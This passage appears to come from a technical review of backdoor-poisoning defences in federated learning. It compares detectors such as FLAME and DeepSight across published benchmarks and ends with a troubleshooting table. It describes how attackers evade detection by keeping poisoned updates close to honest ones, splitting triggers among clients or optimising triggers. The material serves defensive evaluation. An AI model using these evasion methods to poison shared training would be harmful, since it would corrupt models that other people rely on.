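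The kind of unevenness in clients' data matters as well as the amount. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) compares defences when clients have similar data and when they have five kinds of non-IID data. With similar data, nearly all existing defences kept the success rate of backdoor attacks below 10%. Under an untargeted attack, several of them, including FreqFed, lost a lot of accuracy on some kinds of non-IID data.

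An easy dataset can also make a detector look good. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers and found that about 30% tested their defences only on MNIST, which is hard to poison even without a defence. About 40% used only simple attacks. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) report false positive rates below 1% without an attacker for *FL-CLEANER*, as they did for FedCLEAN, but these rates come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and need confirming on harder data.

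The timing of the attack can also change the result. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested an attack that divides a trigger among several clients. The attack worked much less well than originally reported, because the server drew clients at random and the attackers rarely took part in the same rounds. When they did take part together, the attack became stronger and lasted longer.

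### Figures to report together

No single metric is enough to judge a detector. A server that flags every client has perfect recall, one that flags only the most obvious attacker can have high precision, and one that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero. Model accuracy and the attack success rate can look good, as in FLAME's tests, while the server excludes many honest clients.

Dao and colleagues measured false positives separately in rounds without attackers, along with the model's accuracy over the last 30 rounds:

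| Detector | Honest clients flagged | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 99.1% | 61.3% |
| Multi-Krum, told the number of attackers | 0% | 72.5% |
| Plain averaging | none | 74.8% |

FLAME rejected almost two-fifths of honest clients, but its model was only about two points less accurate than one trained with plain averaging. With ten clients per round, as in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, FLAME's majority rule can reject at most 40%, so it rejected nearly as many clients as the rule allows. RFLBAT flagged far fewer honest clients but produced a less accurate model.

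The Multi-Krum row suggests that these differences in accuracy mean little. The server was told that there were no attackers and excluded nobody, so its model should have matched plain averaging. It was 2.3 points less accurate, a gap that may come from other differences between runs. Multi-Krum's 0% false positive rate is also uninformative, because the number of attackers is unknown in practice.

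BackdoorIndicator, which plants a test task in the model instead of clustering clients, shows why recall alone is not enough to judge a detector. On CIFAR-10 it found 99% to 100% of malicious updates under three of five attacks. But only about 13% of the updates it flagged were malicious, roughly the share it would get by flagging every update.

The attack success rate also needs a baseline. Dao and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker optimises the trigger to fool the model. On CIFAR-10, this trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before any client had sent a poisoned update. Multi-Krum caught 82% of malicious updates under this attack, but the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The operator should therefore measure every trigger's success rate on an unpoisoned model.

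Measuring only the last round can also mislead. Under a defence that reverses the learning rate for parameters on which clients disagree, one backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.8% of the time in the last 30 rounds of the attack but had reached a 100% success rate earlier. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that tests should measure an attack's effectiveness, its stability over time and the accuracy it costs. Its experiments suggest that idealised tests often overstate the risk of poisoning, so unrealistic conditions can make the risk look either higher or lower than it is.

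### Clustering defences in independent benchmarks

Dao and colleagues also measured detection during attacks. In their CIFAR-10 test, 10 of 100 clients were malicious, and the server drew 10 clients per round. The attack began after the model had converged, and each attacker added a small fixed patch to 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. Their FEMNIST test had 3,550 writers as clients, and the server drew 30 per round. The data were uneven in both tests.

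| Detector | CIFAR-10: precision, recall | CIFAR-10: attack success | FEMNIST: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 4.1%, 11.5% | 84.2% | 13.5%, 69.4% |
| DeepSight | 6.7%, 10.4% | 68.2% | 58.1%, 93.7% |
| RFLBAT | 26.3%, 36.2% | 39.0% | 18.1%, 23.5% |
| FLDetector | 40.0%, 20.0% | 51.9% | 10.6%, 21.4% |
| No defence | not applicable | 58.2% | not applicable |

(FLAME's own paper calls precision "TPR".)

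On CIFAR-10, FLAME was worse than chance at identifying attackers. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of clients were malicious on average, so flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was 4.1%, so its filter removed mostly honest clients and raised the attackers' share of the averaged updates to roughly 22%. This probably helps explain why the attack succeeded more often with FLAME than without a defence, although the runs may have differed in other ways, such as the server's learning rate.

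DeepSight caught a tenth of the attackers on CIFAR-10 and more than nine-tenths on FEMNIST, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. FLDetector had the same precision and recall under all five attacks on CIFAR-10. A possible explanation is that it raised a single alarm each time and removed the same five clients, two of them malicious, for reasons unrelated to the attack.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared 17 defences against 15 attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used similar data and a Dirichlet split with a parameter of 0.5, and all clients took part in every round. They also compared two ways of training, one in which clients train for a single step per round and one in which they train for several. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the untargeted attacks:

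| Defence | One step, similar data | One step, uneven data | Several steps, similar data | Several steps, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 57.4% | 51.1% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Auror | 65.9% | 28.7% | 67.5% | 61.2% |
| SignGuard | 71.8% | 44.5% | 73.4% | 72.8% |
| FLAME | 74.6% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| Clipping long updates | 65.8% | 63.5% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Median of every parameter | 71.4% | 61.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |

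When clients had similar data, all three clustering defences were better than plain averaging. With uneven data and one step per round, Auror and SignGuard were worse than no defence, and FLAME was barely better. DeepSight fell from 64.0% to 23.6%. Clipping and the median, which exclude no clients, were much more stable. The clustering defences did better when clients trained for several steps per round.

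The defenses ranked differently against targeted attacks, mostly backdoors. In the same four CIFAR-10 settings, these attacks succeeded 12% to 21% of the time against FLAME and 51% to 59% of the time against clipping or the median. Against Auror, they succeeded 9% to 23% of the time in three of the settings, but 57% of the time in the setting with several steps and uneven data.

Attackers also became more effective as their share grew. When Zhang and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 48% of 50 clients on MNIST, FLAME's accuracy under untargeted attacks fell by about 20 percentage points and Krum's by about 35.

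FLAME was therefore one of the best defences in this comparison but one of the worst in the test by Dao and colleagues. The attacks in the two benchmarks began at different stages of training, and Dao and colleagues drew clients at random. The amount of poisoned data does not explain the difference in results, because both benchmarks poisoned 20 images in a batch of 64.

*BackDFL* (2026) tested defences in a setting where clients exchange models directly, without a central server. FLAME was one of the two most consistent defences, but backdoors still succeeded 34% of the time on average. The defences that weakened most when the data became uneven, including Multi-Krum, rely on honest updates being similar or tightly clustered.

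### Attackers who stay close to honest updates

Better calibration cannot make a detector catch every malicious update. The server has to accept the ordinary differences between honest clients for the model to learn from them, so it will also accept an attacker's update that lies within those differences. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general result. For any detector or robust averaging rule that lets the model learn, a malicious update passes if it is close enough to the honest ones.

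They then measured how much this matters in the worst case. Their attackers know which defence the server uses and can see every honest update before sending their own. The tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients. The table shows how many attackers it took to break each defence, first alone and then combined with fine-tuning, in which the server continues to train the shared model on a small set of clean data:

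| Defence | Attackers needed, defence alone | Attackers needed, with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | more than 8 |
| Three distance measures (Huang and colleagues) | 4 | more than 8 |
| Krum | 1 | more than 8 |
| Clipping to a fixed length | 1 | 4 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | not applicable |

With eight attackers, the attack success rate was at least 98% against every defence used alone. The first three combinations kept it to 14%, 36% and 27%, and they also remained effective when the data were uneven, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

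Fenaux and colleagues explain this by how far malicious updates lie from honest ones. Detection and robust averaging work against updates that lie far away. An attacker who stays close can embed a backdoor only weakly, and fine-tuning removes weak backdoors. Combining the two kinds of method therefore covers both cases, while combining two of the same kind leaves the same gap. FLAME already clips updates and adds noise, yet two attackers were enough to break it.

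The protection reduced accuracy. FLAME with fine-tuning reached 74.9%, compared with 83% to 85% without a defence. The server also needs clean data, which in these tests meant 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set. Fenaux and colleagues suggest using public data or data from volunteers. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, because collecting them can conflict with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. The evidence for the combinations is also limited to the attacks tested. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on a detector is also the best attack on its combination with fine-tuning, but an attacker might still find a better attack on the combination.

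A clustering detector therefore needs a second layer that limits the harm from attackers it misses. Clipping takes the least computation. If four of 20 accepted clients are malicious and the server clips every update to the median length $S$, the attackers can move the average by at most $0.2S$ in one round. If the detector removes two of them, the limit falls to $2S/18$, or about $0.11S$. But attackers who push in the same direction for 50 rounds can still move the model a long way. Clipping or robust averaging is a sensible minimum against ordinary attacks, but in these tests only detection with fine-tuning withstood attackers who knew the defence.

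### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The server accepts a split in nearly every round | Honest clients form real groups, or the cut-off is too low | Run honest clients only, recalibrate, and see whether the smaller group has the same members each time |
| The server never accepts a split, even with planted attackers | The cut-off is too high, noise hides the groups, or there is only one attacker | Separate the planted attackers by hand and calculate the silhouette of that split |
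| Flagged clients change at random from round to round | The algorithm is cutting a single group in two | Compare the split with splits of artificial data that have no groups |
| The server flags the same honest clients again and again | They have unusual data or little data | Calculate the false positive rate for each client, and ask them about their data |
| Recall is high, but precision is close to the attackers' share | The server flags almost everyone | Measure the false positive rate without attackers |
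| Recall is near zero and the server flags most honest clients | The server has labelled the wrong group | Cap the flagged group at half of the clients and test another labelling rule |
| Precision and recall are identical under every attack | The detector is reacting to something other than the attack | Compare the flagged clients with those in a run without attackers |
| The model is accurate, but the server excludes many clients | The remaining clients have similar data, or the model was already trained | Start from an untrained model and measure accuracy for each client and class |
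| The server removes most attackers, but the backdoor still works | One long update was enough, or the trigger also fools a clean model | Clip updates, and try the trigger on a model that nobody has poisoned |
| False alarms become more common late in training | Updates have become shorter, but a threshold has stayed fixed | Rescale the statistics in each round and calibrate early and late rounds separately |
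| Results are good with one seed or dataset only | The original test was too easy or too small | Use 20 seeds and a second dataset with natural differences between clients |
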